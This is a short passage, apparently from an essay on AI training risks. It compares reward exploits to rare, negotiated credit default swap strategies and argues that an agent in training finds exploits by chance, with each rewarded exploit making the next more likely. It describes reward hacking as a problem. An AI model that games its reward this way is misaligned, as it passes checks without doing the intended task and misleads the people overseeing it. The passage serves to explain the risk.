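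In another respect, the comparison understates the difficulty of the problem. Opportunistic CDS strategies were rare, and someone had to devise and negotiate each one. An agent in training can find an exploit by chance. If that happens once in a thousand attempts, a run of 10,000 will contain about ten examples, and each one that earns a reward makes the next more likely.
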